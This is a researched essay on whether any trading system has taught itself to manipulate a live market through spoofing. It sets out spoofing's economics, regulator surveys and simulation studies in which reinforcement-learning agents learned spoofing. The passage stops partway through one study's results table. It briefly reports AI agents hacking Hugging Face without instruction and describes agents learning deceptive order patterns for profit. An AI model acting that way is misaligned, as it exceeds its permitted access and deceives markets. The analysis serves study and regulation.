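# Has Any Trading System Taught Itself to Manipulate a Live Market?

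## What spoofing is, and what would count as a learned case

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand and the price moves. People have spoofed by hand and have written programs to do it faster. Researchers have also trained trading agents purely to make money and seen some of them take up spoofing in simulated markets, which raises the question of whether the same thing has happened on a real exchange without anyone intending it. Manipulation is learned if the manipulative order pattern arose from training and no designer or operator chose or wanted it. In programmed manipulation, a person specified the pattern in code or instructions.

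Software does most of the trading on many exchanges. According to *Algorithmic Trading* (2023), a bulletin from the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), algorithms accounted for 74% of transactions on Dutch venues in November 2020. Most of these programs follow rules that people wrote, at least in part, and it matters a great deal how much of a program's behaviour comes from training.

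### The order book

Buyers and sellers on an electronic exchange usually trade through an order book, the exchange's live list of unfilled buy and sell orders, ranked by price. Each entry is a limit order, which sets either the highest price a buyer will pay (a bid) or the lowest price a seller will accept (an ask). It stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. A trader who doesn't want to wait can trade immediately at the best price on the other side of the book.

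Cancelling orders is normal. A market maker, a firm that quotes prices to both buyers and sellers and earns the difference, withdraws and replaces its orders whenever its estimate of the right price changes. An exchange therefore cannot treat a cancelled order as suspicious in itself, and a spoofer can hide among a very large number of innocent cancellations.

The computer scientist Xintong Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, gave a small sample book, before and after a spoofer adds one large bid:

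| Side | Price | Quantity before | Quantity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 101.12 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask | 101.10 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask | 101.04 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask | 101.03 | 8 | 8 |
| Bid | 101.01 | 3 | 3 |
| Bid | 101.00 | 2 | 202 |
| Bid | 100.99 | 11 | 11 |
| Bid | 100.98 | 18 | 18 |

At first the visible bids add up to 34 units and the visible asks to 47, so there is more for sale than buyers want. The false bid raises the bid total to 234 units, about five times the ask total. It is one cent below the best bid, where everyone can see it, but sellers have to fill the 3 units bid at 101.01 before they reach it.

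Other traders react because the book often carries information about where the price is going. A rise in bids, for example, may mean that the price is about to go up. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study of Dutch high-frequency trading firms, lists the quantities in the book and the imbalance between its two sides among the inputs the firms use to predict prices. In the market model Wang used, traders who learned from the book did well as long as nobody spoofed, and their presence made prices more accurate. When a spoofer entered, learning from the book lost them money, and traders who ignored it gained.

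False orders also have a larger effect in thinly traded securities. In a June 2026 memorandum on a spoofing prosecution, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that each false order there makes up a larger share of the visible supply or demand, so even a few can move the best quoted price.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares when the best bid is $50.00, so selling immediately would bring in $50,000. The trader first posts a false bid for 20,000 shares at $49.99. Other participants take this for real demand and raise their own bids, which lifts the best bid to $50.03. The trader then sells the 1,000 shares for $50,030, gaining $30, and cancels the false bid.

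The danger is that a large seller turns up before the cancellation and fills the bid. The trader then owns 20,000 unwanted shares. If the trader can get rid of them only at 2 cents less than they cost, the loss is $400. The $30 from the original sale comes in either way, so with a probability *p* of a fill the average profit per attempt is

30 − 400*p* dollars,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 30/400, or 7.5%.

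More generally, the tactic pays when *p* is less than (*q* × *r*) / (*Q* × *l*), where *q* is the number of shares the trader really wants to sell, *r* the rise in price, *Q* the size of the false bid and *l* the loss per share if someone fills it. A bigger false bid may convince more people, but it also makes a fill more expensive. At 40,000 shares, with the same 3-cent rise, the threshold drops to 3.75%. The threshold drops by the same amount if the price responds only half the time. The formula leaves out trading fees and the risk of a fine, both of which would lower the threshold further.

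The $30 does not depend on intent. A human spoofer knows why the price went up, but someone who had merely noticed that sales go better after a large bid would make the same $30.

### Two ways for a trading system to learn

Trading systems can use machine learning in different parts, and only some of these uses let training affect which orders the system sends. The two methods relevant here are supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

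In supervised learning, a model learns to make predictions from labelled examples. A firm might collect millions of past states of the order book, label each with the price one second later, and adjust the model's weights until its predictions come close to the labels. The AFM gives the example of a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts whether the price will be higher in one second. A rule written by a programmer then sends a buy order if the model predicts a rise. Training can change when this program buys, but it can't add a new kind of order to the rule.

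Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by trial and error. The designer supplies an action set (the orders, cancellations and amendments the system can send) and a reward function (the number training should maximise, such as trading profit). The system tries actions in various market conditions, and those that led to more reward become more frequent. In the AFM's example, a market maker's system can place a bid at any of 100 price levels. In past runs, bidding at the fifth-best level was most profitable in the current state of the book, so the system bids there. The programmer supplied the 100 options without knowing which one the system would pick.

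Suppose such a system takes the place of the trader with 1,000 shares to sell. It can place and cancel orders on both sides of the book, and its reward is the money it gets for the shares. While exploring, it will sometimes have a large bid standing when it sells. If other traders respond as in the example and the bid is filled 2% of the time, those episodes earn on average $22 more than a plain sale (the $30 gain less 2% of $400). The bid brings in nothing by itself, but reinforcement learning can credit an early action with a reward that arrives several steps later. Over many episodes the system would learn to post the bid regularly and then cancel it, because leaving it in place leads to the $400 losses.

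The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes the same route. An algorithm may find that buy orders help it sell at a better price, and nothing in its training tests whether the orders mislead anyone. An execution algorithm carries out a trade someone else has decided on, usually by splitting up a large order. If it is rewarded for a good average price, it has the same incentive as an algorithm trading for speculative profit.

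This story holds only if the system's action set includes the necessary orders and it trains where other traders, real or simulated, react to what it does. If either condition fails, the extra $22 never shows up in training.

### What a confirmed case would need

A confirmed case of learned manipulation would have to meet four conditions:

1. The system sent real orders to a real trading venue.
2. The orders formed a pattern that meets a definition of manipulation.
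3. The pattern had its origin in training.
4. No person chose the pattern or wanted it.

Requiring real orders rules out every simulation, however realistic. It also rules out historical replay, in which a strategy runs on recorded market data that does not react to the strategy's orders.

Descriptions of spoofing vary in breadth, which makes it harder to say what counts as a recognised pattern. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) describes it as placing an order and quickly cancelling it before it executes. Taken literally, that would cover much of an honest market maker's ordinary activity. Sullivan & Cromwell's definition is narrower, requiring that the trader intend to cancel the order when placing it and be trying to create a false impression of supply or demand. But this definition depends on a state of mind, and it is unclear what would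 count as one in a trained model. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) raises the same difficulty for American manipulation law in general. Visible conduct is a workable substitute for establishing what happened, as opposed to who is liable. The relevant pattern is large orders on one side of the book that repeatedly disappear after smaller orders on the other side trade at prices the large orders improved.

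It is harder to establish from outside that a system learned to spoof in training. Exchange records contain the orders, but a system programmed to spoof can send the same orders as one that learned to. Somebody would have to examine the code, the reward function and the training history to tell which it was.

The condition that no person chose the pattern excludes some systems that did learn their behaviour. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, used reinforcement learning to train three kinds of trading agent, one of them a "manipulator", and defined each kind by its reward function. The designer had decided that this agent should be a manipulator, whatever tactics it learned. A firm that did the same on a live exchange would be manipulating the market on purpose. If a firm instead discovered that its system had learned to spoof and left it running because the profits were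 good, only the trading before the discovery would qualify. The spoofing would still have originated in training, but after the discovery somebody wanted the result.

### Near misses

Several kinds of real event resemble learned manipulation closely enough that a headline, or a hurried reader, could confuse them with it.

Most spoofing cases concern people who did it deliberately, some of them using programs built for the purpose. The best-known is Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader whom American and British authorities fined together with his firm, Panther Energy Trading. *High-frequency trader fined $3.1 million for market manipulation*, a report on Risk.net, called it the first case of its kind. A chart of his trading that Wang reproduces from the UK regulator covers about six-tenths of a second. It shows large false orders on one side of the book and a genuine order on the other,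 and then the sides swap. Coscia devised the plan, and a machine carried it out at that speed. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, the founder of Greenroots Capital Management, pleaded guilty over a scheme that, according to prosecutors, involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing. Sullivan & Cromwell report that investigators found notes on his computer about hiding and randomising the pattern. Such evidence settles whether a trader intended to spoof, but it would be missing if a system had learned to spoof by itself.

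People can also use AI to manipulate markets on purpose. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* that it would be foolish not to expect "intentional manipulation enhanced by AI". Manipulation can also happen outside the order book. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* describes an example the AFM cited, in which promoters used social media and fake analyst videos to push Chinese funds traded on Nasdaq to retail investors, and the holders dumped their shares after the price soared. People planned that deception and aimed it at human investors.

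In other cases a learning system is the target. Wang treats spoofing as related to the adversarial attack, in which someone feeds a machine-learning model inputs designed to make it err. A false bid can distort the predictions of a model already in use and contaminate the data on which firms train the next one. The AFM points out that trading firms rely on similar inputs, so one firm can guess how another's predictions will respond and steer them. The targeted firm may take a while to notice, since a single input such as book imbalance may enter its model in ten different combinations. False news can have a similar effect. In April 2025 a post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, wrongly claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs, and within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain. The AFM attributes the speed of the swing partly to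 trading models that reacted to the rumour, though none of these models had learned to deceive.

Faulty algorithms are perhaps the easiest cases to mistake for learned spoofing. The AFM describes a market maker's program that reacted to its own orders. When it detected its own new order in the book, it cancelled its orders, and the cancellation triggered another new order, which restarted the cycle. The result was an unintended burst of orders and cancellations that could look a good deal like spoofing in a message log. In a learned case, the pattern persists because its profits earned reward in training, whereas this loop arose because the program processed its own activity as if it were another trader's.

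Tacit collusion is the closest behaviour to learned spoofing, since it too can arise from training without anyone intending it. In tacit collusion, competing systems settle into prices that benefit them all without communicating or agreeing. An algorithm may learn, for instance, that aggressive price cuts only provoke similar cuts from rivals, and so stop making them. Fortune reported on research from the Wharton School in which simulated traders began to collude in this way without being instructed to. Tacit collusion does harm by reducing competition, however, and doesn't require false orders or anyone misreading the order book. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising, so the distinction may become less clear in future. Even so,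 evidence of collusion alone would not show that a system had learned to spoof.

### The public record in late 2026

Recent news has not produced a case of a trading system teaching itself to manipulate a live market. In *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI’s Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026), lawyers at Ropes & Gray drew their examples of AI agents finding manipulative strategies without human direction from academic studies. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without human instruction, the securities lawyer Joseph Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asked how regulators could respond to a hypothetical similar incident in the securities markets. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, scheduled a panel for 28 October on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants,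 according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that such agents could collude, but Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, did not report that any had.

The lack of cases may be partly because there are few such agents to observe. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that some traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system could learn to manipulate a market without replacing a trader. The AFM says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, but that firms may already use self-learning algorithms for narrower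 jobs such as improving execution.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case that meets all four conditions. People disagree about what this means, because the record would look the same whether no system had learned to manipulate a live market or some had done so without anyone recognising it.

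## The view that trading systems in use are too restricted to learn manipulation

The simplest explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that there have been none. On this view, the systems that firms run on real exchanges cannot learn to spoof, because people wrote the rules for sending orders and training changes only the forecasts those rules use. This view could be wrong if such a system can still discover spoofing, or if firms also use other kinds of systems.

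### Why a price predictor does not discover spoofing

Consider again a program in which a model predicts the price one second ahead and a hand-written rule buys when the forecast is high enough. Training typically adjusts the model's weights *w* to make the total error

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *w*))²

as small as possible. Here *x*ᵢ is a recorded state of the order book, *f*(*x*ᵢ, *w*) is the model's forecast, and *y*ᵢ is the price one second later. Every *x* and *y* in the sum is fixed before training starts, and the program's profits don't appear in it at all. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected total reward,

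E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ],

where each reward depends on the orders the system has sent. The $30 that the false bid earned in the earlier example would show up in the second sum but never in the first.

A forecasting model may well learn the price pattern that spoofers exploit. If prices often rise after large bids appear, training will give large bids a positive weight. But under its hand-written rule, the program can use this only to buy when somebody else posts a large bid, which makes it a possible victim of spoofing. To spoof, it would have to post a large bid of its own and sell into the rise, and it has no rule for doing that.

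Retraining on newer data makes little difference. That data will include the program's own orders and their effects, so the model may learn to forecast a rise after the program's own bids. The rule would then buy more, pushing the price up further. This could be costly or disruptive, but it would not earn a spoofer's profit, because the program would be buying into the rise it caused instead of selling.

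### Inside four Dutch trading firms

The best evidence that real systems are built this way comes from an AFM investigation carried out in 2022 and published in 2023. According to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, it covered four major proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). The regulator designed a survey with input from several trading firms, then went through the answers in interviews with the firms' specialists. It asked only about algorithms that decide for themselves what to trade, not execution algorithms. The firms mainly engaged in market making or arbitrage (profiting from price differences between related instruments) over very short periods.

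At these firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms trading equities and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all the models used supervised learning, and they ranged from linear regressions to neural networks, with hundreds or thousands of inputs. In options trading, firms used machine learning less to set order prices and more to estimate quantities such as volatility. The firms updated the models' weights regularly, so a program's behaviour could change without anyone rewriting its rules.

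The AFM calls an algorithm "implicitly" based on machine learning if a model supplies a value at a fixed point in otherwise conventional code, and "explicitly" based on it if the model largely determines which action to take. Most of the algorithms it encountered were implicit. They used hard-coded rules to send, amend or cancel orders after a prediction. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, although most thought it might become promising.

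A spoofer only needs to send, cancel and amend orders. These programs could do all three, so they could have spoofed if someone had written rules for it. They could not learn to spoof because training did not affect which messages they sent or when.

The AFM's table of risks is consistent with this. The entry for algorithms that learn to manipulate is "No", because the models predicted prices and were not free to choose their actions, though it adds that people could still program them to manipulate. Another row has the entry "Not encountered although possible". Its heading is about algorithms programmed to manipulate, but its description is of machine-learning algorithms that might be more prone to manipulate unintentionally. Because the row combines the two, we can't infer much from "possible" about learned manipulation in particular.

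The firms agreed. They told the regulator that supervised models did not raise the risk of learned manipulation as long as they predicted prices and the possible actions were limited and hard-coded.

The AFM warns that these findings don't represent high-frequency trading in general and are a snapshot of a fast-changing technology. They are now four years old. The regulator studied only the algorithms' inner workings, not how the algorithms affected each other in the market. It relied on firms' survey and interview answers, so "not encountered" doesn't mean that a search of the firms' order records found no spoofing.

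Although the AFM's findings offer the best support for this view, the regulator considers it likely, based partly on conversations with academics, that a trading algorithm using reinforcement learning would learn to manipulate the market if other algorithms were susceptible and manipulating them was profitable. The algorithm might do so across several markets or instruments at once, which would make the manipulation hard to detect. The AFM also expected that firms elsewhere in algorithmic trading were already using reinforcement learning.

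### Tuning the rules

Hand-written rules have a weak point even without reinforcement learning, because firms increasingly let software set the numbers in them, such as the size of an order or its distance from the best price. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports that 65% of surveyed proprietary traders that used AI, or planned to soon, named optimising the parameters of trading algorithms as a use.

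In a hypothetical example, a market maker's program always has one bid and one ask in the book. When either trades, the program cancels the other and posts a new pair, which is an ordinary way to make a market. The size of each quote and its distance from the best price are adjustable, which gives four settings. An optimiser tries ten values for each setting, or 10,000 combinations in all, and keeps the combination that earns the most in live trading.

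One of these combinations is a bid for 20,000 shares just below the best bid and an ask for 1,000 shares at the best ask. The large bid makes buyers more willing to pay a higher price. When the small ask trades, the program cancels the bid, as its rule has always required. The orders now look like spoofing, although training changed only four numbers and gave the program no new type of action. Another hand-written rule, requiring both quotes to be the same size, would leave 1,000 combinations, none with this imbalance.

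The optimiser would find the pattern only if it measured profits in a market that reacts to the program's orders, which rules out historical replay. The AFM survey doesn't report what data firms use for tuning or which parameters they tune, so there is no evidence that anyone has reached spoofing by this route. Still, the example shows that "we only use supervised learning" is not quite enough assurance. We would also need to know that profits from the system's own orders don't affect how it places later ones.

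### What firms were using by late 2026

More recent evidence covers many more firms than the 2022 investigation, but in less depth. The most detailed source on trading itself is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body made up of market participants. The review, based on discussions with practitioners, found that AI was most commonly used in small modules of larger trading systems, for example to forecast prices and volumes or to estimate how easy it would be to trade. The modules pass their output to a conventional program, and only that program sends orders to the market, much as in the Dutch firms.

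Some AI takes part in trading decisions. A smart order router, for instance, picks the exchange for each order and may split a large order into parts. If those are its only choices, it can't spoof, because every order it sends belongs to a trade that someone wants to make. The FMSB found no AI trading with full autonomy, and it understood that nobody in wholesale markets was using generative AI to trade directly.

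It also describes controls outside the AI that check each order before it reaches an exchange, including limits on price, order size and total position. These limits cap the damage a faulty model can do but are poorly suited to stopping a spoofer. The false bid in the earlier worked example was one cent below the best price, so it would pass any reasonable price limit. It would also pass a size limit of more than 20,000 shares, and once cancelled it adds nothing to the trader's position. Preventing spoofing requires a control that checks the whole sequence of orders.

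An FMSB review describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers use reinforcement learning to make markets in corporate bonds. An agent might discover that placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them affects its chances of a trade. The review concludes that such a system needs independent controls that can detect prohibited patterns. In another hypothetical case, reinforcement learning optimises the execution of currency trades. Neither case describes a system in use.

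The FMSB review is slanted, since its contributors come from the industry that would be subject to any new regulation, and one of its stated aims is to make the debate "less sensitive to theoretical concerns". Officials still take it seriously. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms for now mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, cites the review for the claim about current use, so her statement is not independent evidence.

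The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets, also survey firms directly. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure covers all uses in finance, including fraud checks and customer service, not just trading systems.

The fourth and newest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reported that autonomous trading and execution remained limited. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed further figures from the Financial Times in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Four in five respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than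 a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The article also named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

The earlier figure of 2% is a share of AI uses and the later one is a share of firms, so they don't show that nothing changed in two years. The later figure may also represent only two firms, because there were about 100 complete responses.

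*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) presents an EU-wide survey by the European markets regulator (ESMA) and national authorities. Respondents reported 836 uses of AI, of which 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. At the four Dutch firms, by contrast, nearly every equity and futures algorithm contained machine learning. The results differ largely because of who answered the survey. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 responses and the Netherlands 8, and a third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer.

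| Survey | Respondents | Findings on learning and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AFM, 2022 | 4 Dutch proprietary traders | No reinforcement learning; hard-coded actions |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 regulated UK firms | 2% of AI uses fully autonomous |
| AFM, first half of 2025 | 323 Dutch institutions | 13 with reinforcement learning; 78% with no plans for AI agents in the next 12 months |
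| ESMA, third quarter of 2025 | 728 EU firms | 5% of AI uses highly autonomous |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | About 100 regulated UK firms | 2% gave agents high autonomy, as 凤凰网 reported |

The Dutch survey of 323 institutions fits this view least well. Among respondents that used machine learning, 36 used supervised learning and 13, or 29%, used reinforcement learning. The AFM says these results are in line with its earlier investigation. Supervised learning was dominant in both, but in 2022 the AFM had found no reinforcement learning.

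The rise from zero to 13 doesn't measure growth, because the second survey included fund managers, trading platforms and many others besides proprietary traders. The AFM doesn't say what the 13 used reinforcement learning for. One might use it to divide a portfolio between shares and bonds once a month, with no influence on individual orders, while another might use it to place orders in a live book. The respondents also included firms still planning to adopt AI. After this survey, it is no longer safe to say that Dutch firms don't use the technique, but it is unclear whether any of them trades with it.

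Market participants, including the traders who spoke to St. Clair, mostly describe a cautious industry. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, November 2026) reports on a survey in which nearly half of firms had generative AI in production.

### Systems that do learn how to place orders

Banks that execute trades for clients have nevertheless used reinforcement learning commercially for years. Royal Bank of Canada's investment bank, RBC Capital Markets, launched an execution platform called Aiden in 2020 and says it uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. JPMorgan's researchers wrote in 2018 that the bank was already running the second generation of a reinforcement-learning engine for placing limit orders. The 2022 Dutch investigation would have missed both systems because it covered proprietary traders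 and excluded execution algorithms.

These systems send real orders, and training affects how they do it. Whether they could spoof depends mainly on which side of the book they can use. Suppose a client wants to buy 1,000 shares. The algorithm benefits if the price falls, and to push it down by spoofing, it would have to post false asks. If it can only send buy orders, it can only post large bids. These tend to raise the price the client pays, so training would steer the algorithm away from them.

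An execution algorithm normally has little need for orders on the opposite side, so a bank loses almost nothing by excluding them. The JPMorgan researchers described their engine's action set as bounded. This supports the idea that firms restrict their learning systems, though it contradicts the idea that they have none. But the public description doesn't list every order the engine may send, so an outsider can't rule out spoofing altogether.

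Aiden's first algorithm aimed at the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), a target that gives limited protection against manipulation. The VWAP is the average price of all trades over a period, with larger trades counting for more. A buyer who manipulates the price downward also lowers this benchmark, but can still gain if the benchmark falls by less than the price the buyer pays. Suppose that false asks lower the price by 3 cents only while the algorithm is buying, and that trades at those moments make up 10% of the total volume. The algorithm then pays 3 cents less per share while the VWAP falls by only 0.3 cents, so it beats the benchmark by an extra 2.7 cents. If such an algorithm cannot spoof, the reason is its action set and the conditions of its training, not its target.

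All this is compatible with JPMorgan not letting AI decide on trades. An execution algorithm doesn't decide whether to buy or sell, but it does choose the prices, sizes and timing of the orders, and spoofing depends on those choices. A bank can therefore truthfully say that people make all its trading decisions even if a learning system places the orders.

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on the exchange Hyperliquid, in a public contest called Alpha Arena. At each step a model could only bet on a rising price, bet on a falling price, hold, or close a position. It could not leave a large order in the book and cancel it later, so it could not spoof. The sums were also far too small to give a false impression of demand in a market as large as bitcoin's. Nof1 did not retrain the models on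 their profits during the contest, so they could not have learned a tactic from repeated success.

The contest's organisers set all these restrictions. A programmer could instead connect a language model directly to an exchange and let it place and cancel limit orders. The model would not need thousands of trials to discover spoofing, because its training text contains many descriptions of it. If it spoofed without anyone asking it to or wanting it to, the orders could meet the conditions for a learned case, although the model would have learned the pattern from accounts of human spoofers.

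The FMSB's finding on generative AI was about wholesale markets, where the board's members do business. The contest shows that on a crypto exchange open to nearly anyone, an experimenter can let a model trade without a bank's permission.

### What the surveys miss

The AFM found that whether a firm said it used machine learning to trade depended heavily on the wording of the question. A firm might answer "no" when asked whether it used machine learning in its trading, but "yes" when asked whether its trading algorithms used a machine-learning model's output to set a price or a volatility. The "no" may be sincere, since the model in such a firm only makes estimates and a different program does the trading.

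Definitions of "agent" also vary. ESMA defined AI agents as language models with access to external tools, which might include tools for trading. A market-making system trained by reinforcement learning contains no language model, so it would not count as an agent under this definition, however freely it traded. The AFM defined the term more widely, to cover any AI system able to act for a user with minimal or no human intervention. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about claims of adoption because the term has no clear definition.

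The meaning of "autonomy" may also vary between surveys. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. In the British survey later that year, 2% of firms gave agents a high degree of autonomy. Both figures could be accurate if one survey counted agents that file documents by themselves and the other counted only something closer to independent trading.

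Firms may also not know what they are using. 凤凰网 reported that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that respondents to the British survey considered most important. Only 24% said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. An asset manager that sends its orders through a bank's execution algorithm may not know whether the algorithm learned its behaviour or follows fixed rules.

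The surveys also missed some traders. The British and Dutch surveys went to regulated firms. ESMA's respondents included some crypto businesses, but a firm that trades its own money on an offshore crypto exchange may not need a licence, and would then not receive a questionnaire. Such a firm may also lack the compliance staff and independent controls that the FMSB's reassurance depends on. Many crypto tokens are thinly traded, so a learning system would have more to gain from discovering spoofing there than in a large company's shares.

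Finally, trading firms keep their methods secret. Before a 2026 bond-market conference in Boston, Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, wrote that the panels might present only the more conservative work firms were doing. In the preparatory calls, participants said that live use in core trading was still limited, and one described his own firm's progress as "not yet". Live use may well be limited at most firms, but a firm with a profitable learning system has a commercial reason to say as little as possible about it, and would also have a legal reason if the system had learned to spoof.

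## The view that a profit-seeking learner will find manipulation

Firms choose the limits that keep most trading systems from learning to spoof, and they can change those limits. Several researchers have studied what might happen if they did. Their work supports the view that a system that learns by trial and error and is rewarded for profit will find manipulation once it is free to send the necessary orders, even if nobody intends it to, because manipulation makes money. The evidence comes from simulations and mathematical models, and the studies differ a good deal in how much their designers did to make manipulation likely.

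### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. Other traders react to what they see in the market.
2. Moving them brings in more than it costs.
3. The system can place and cancel orders freely.
4. Nothing in the reward function penalises the tactic.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each market condition. Let *J* be the expected total reward from following a policy, *m* the best policy that includes manipulation, and *h* the best honest one. Training for profit favours manipulation when

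*J*(*m*) − *J*(*h*) > *C*,

where *C* is the expected penalty for manipulating, as far as the reward function counts it. The first three premises make the left side positive, and the fourth sets *C* to zero.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that training ends in manipulation. The system also has to try the right orders in the right sequence, often enough for their benefit to stand out from the noise in prices. It may settle on a decent honest strategy before that happens. The argument therefore establishes a tendency, and measuring its strength requires experiments.

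Exchange data support the premise about other traders. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured trading in six large technology stocks on Nasdaq in April 2023. They called the book buy-heavy when the best bid had more than twice the quantity of the best ask, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. In Apple shares, market orders to buy arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. Those that arrived when the book was buy-heavy were smaller on average, but their total volume was nearly four times as high.

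The reaction may also depend on an order's position in the book. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a model on data from cryptocurrency exchanges to predict price movements from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. Neither study shows that a false order moves the market as much as a genuine one.

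### Choosing from a menu that includes spoofing

A very small model shows most clearly why a profit-maximiser would spoof if spoofing pays. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) represented a trader in a rising futures market as a piece moving around a grid. Each square is a level of investment growth, and the trader tries to reach the highest. One square is blocked, representing a contract that trades too thinly to buy. The trader has nine actions: four honest purchases and sales, a "manipulative" version of each, and doing nothing. A manipulative purchase represents a whole spoofing sequence and moves the block to another square.

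Nearly every move, honest or manipulative, carried a penalty of 1, and reaching the target earned a reward of 1. Under these rules, manipulative actions were among the best choices in most squares, usually tied with an honest one. From one square, a trader who spoofed could reach the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the penalty for manipulative actions to as much as 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, since spoofing was still among the best choices in some squares even when it shifted the block only one time in ten.

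They also simulated the strategies on past prices of two American stock indices over 92-day periods. Spoofing earned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85% and holding the contracts 5.83%. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation, which was about 6 percentage points for both active strategies. Past index prices can't respond to a trader's orders, so spoofing's advantage presumably came from the extra growth that manipulation produces in the model.

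The designers made spoofing available as a single action and chose a grid in which it could be optimal, noting that in other grids it might not be. Their method, value iteration, calculates the best action from the known rules of the grid, without trial and error. The model is therefore more useful for studying penalties than for showing whether a learner would discover manipulation on its own.

Cartea (2020) reached a similar conclusion about penalties in a talk at Oxford on an investor who uses false bids to sell a holding for more money. As the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) rose, the investor's best strategy relied less on spoofing, and a large enough fine eliminated spoofing altogether. In the earlier worked example, a false bid added an average of $22 to each sale. If one attempt in a million led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed $22 million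 to cancel the gain.

In both models, however, the trader's objective includes the fine. The prospect of a fine may well deter a firm's managers, but it can't influence a system trained on trading profit alone. Somebody would have to add the fine to the reward. Byrd (2022) points out in *Learning Not to Spoof* that many financial rules refer to intent and need interpretation, and that the penalties come years later.

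### An agent that put the sequence together itself

In Byrd's own experiment, the learner had no ready-made spoofing action. The simulated stock market contained 500 traders who placed orders at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded whenever the price differed from their valuation, and 10 high-frequency traders who predicted short-term price moves from the imbalance of the order book. A false bid could directly mislead only these ten. The learner's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the high-frequency traders' messages took at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long.

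The agent used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. It saw the market as a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it owned shares, whether it had unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It had six actions:

- buy a fixed number of shares immediately;
- post a bid slightly below the current price;
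- sell all its shares;
- cancel all unfilled orders;
- replace an old bid with a new one;
- do nothing.

The agent's reward was its dollar gain or loss each time it closed a position, minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. None of the six actions is manipulative by itself. To spoof, the agent has to buy shares, post a bid it doesn't need, sell after the price has risen, and then cancel the bid.

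Byrd let the agent train for ten simulated market days, tested it on ten more, and repeated the process ten times. A restricted version, which could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, earned an average of $405 a day and never spoofed. With all six actions, the results depended on the size of the bid, which Byrd set:

| Shares in the bid | Agent's mean daily profit | Mean daily loss of a book-reading trader |
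|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | $118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | $293,520 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | $499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | $546,697 |
| 2,000 | $96,195 | $614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | $756,587 |

(The last column leaves out the book-reading trader closest to the exchange, whose results Byrd listed separately.)

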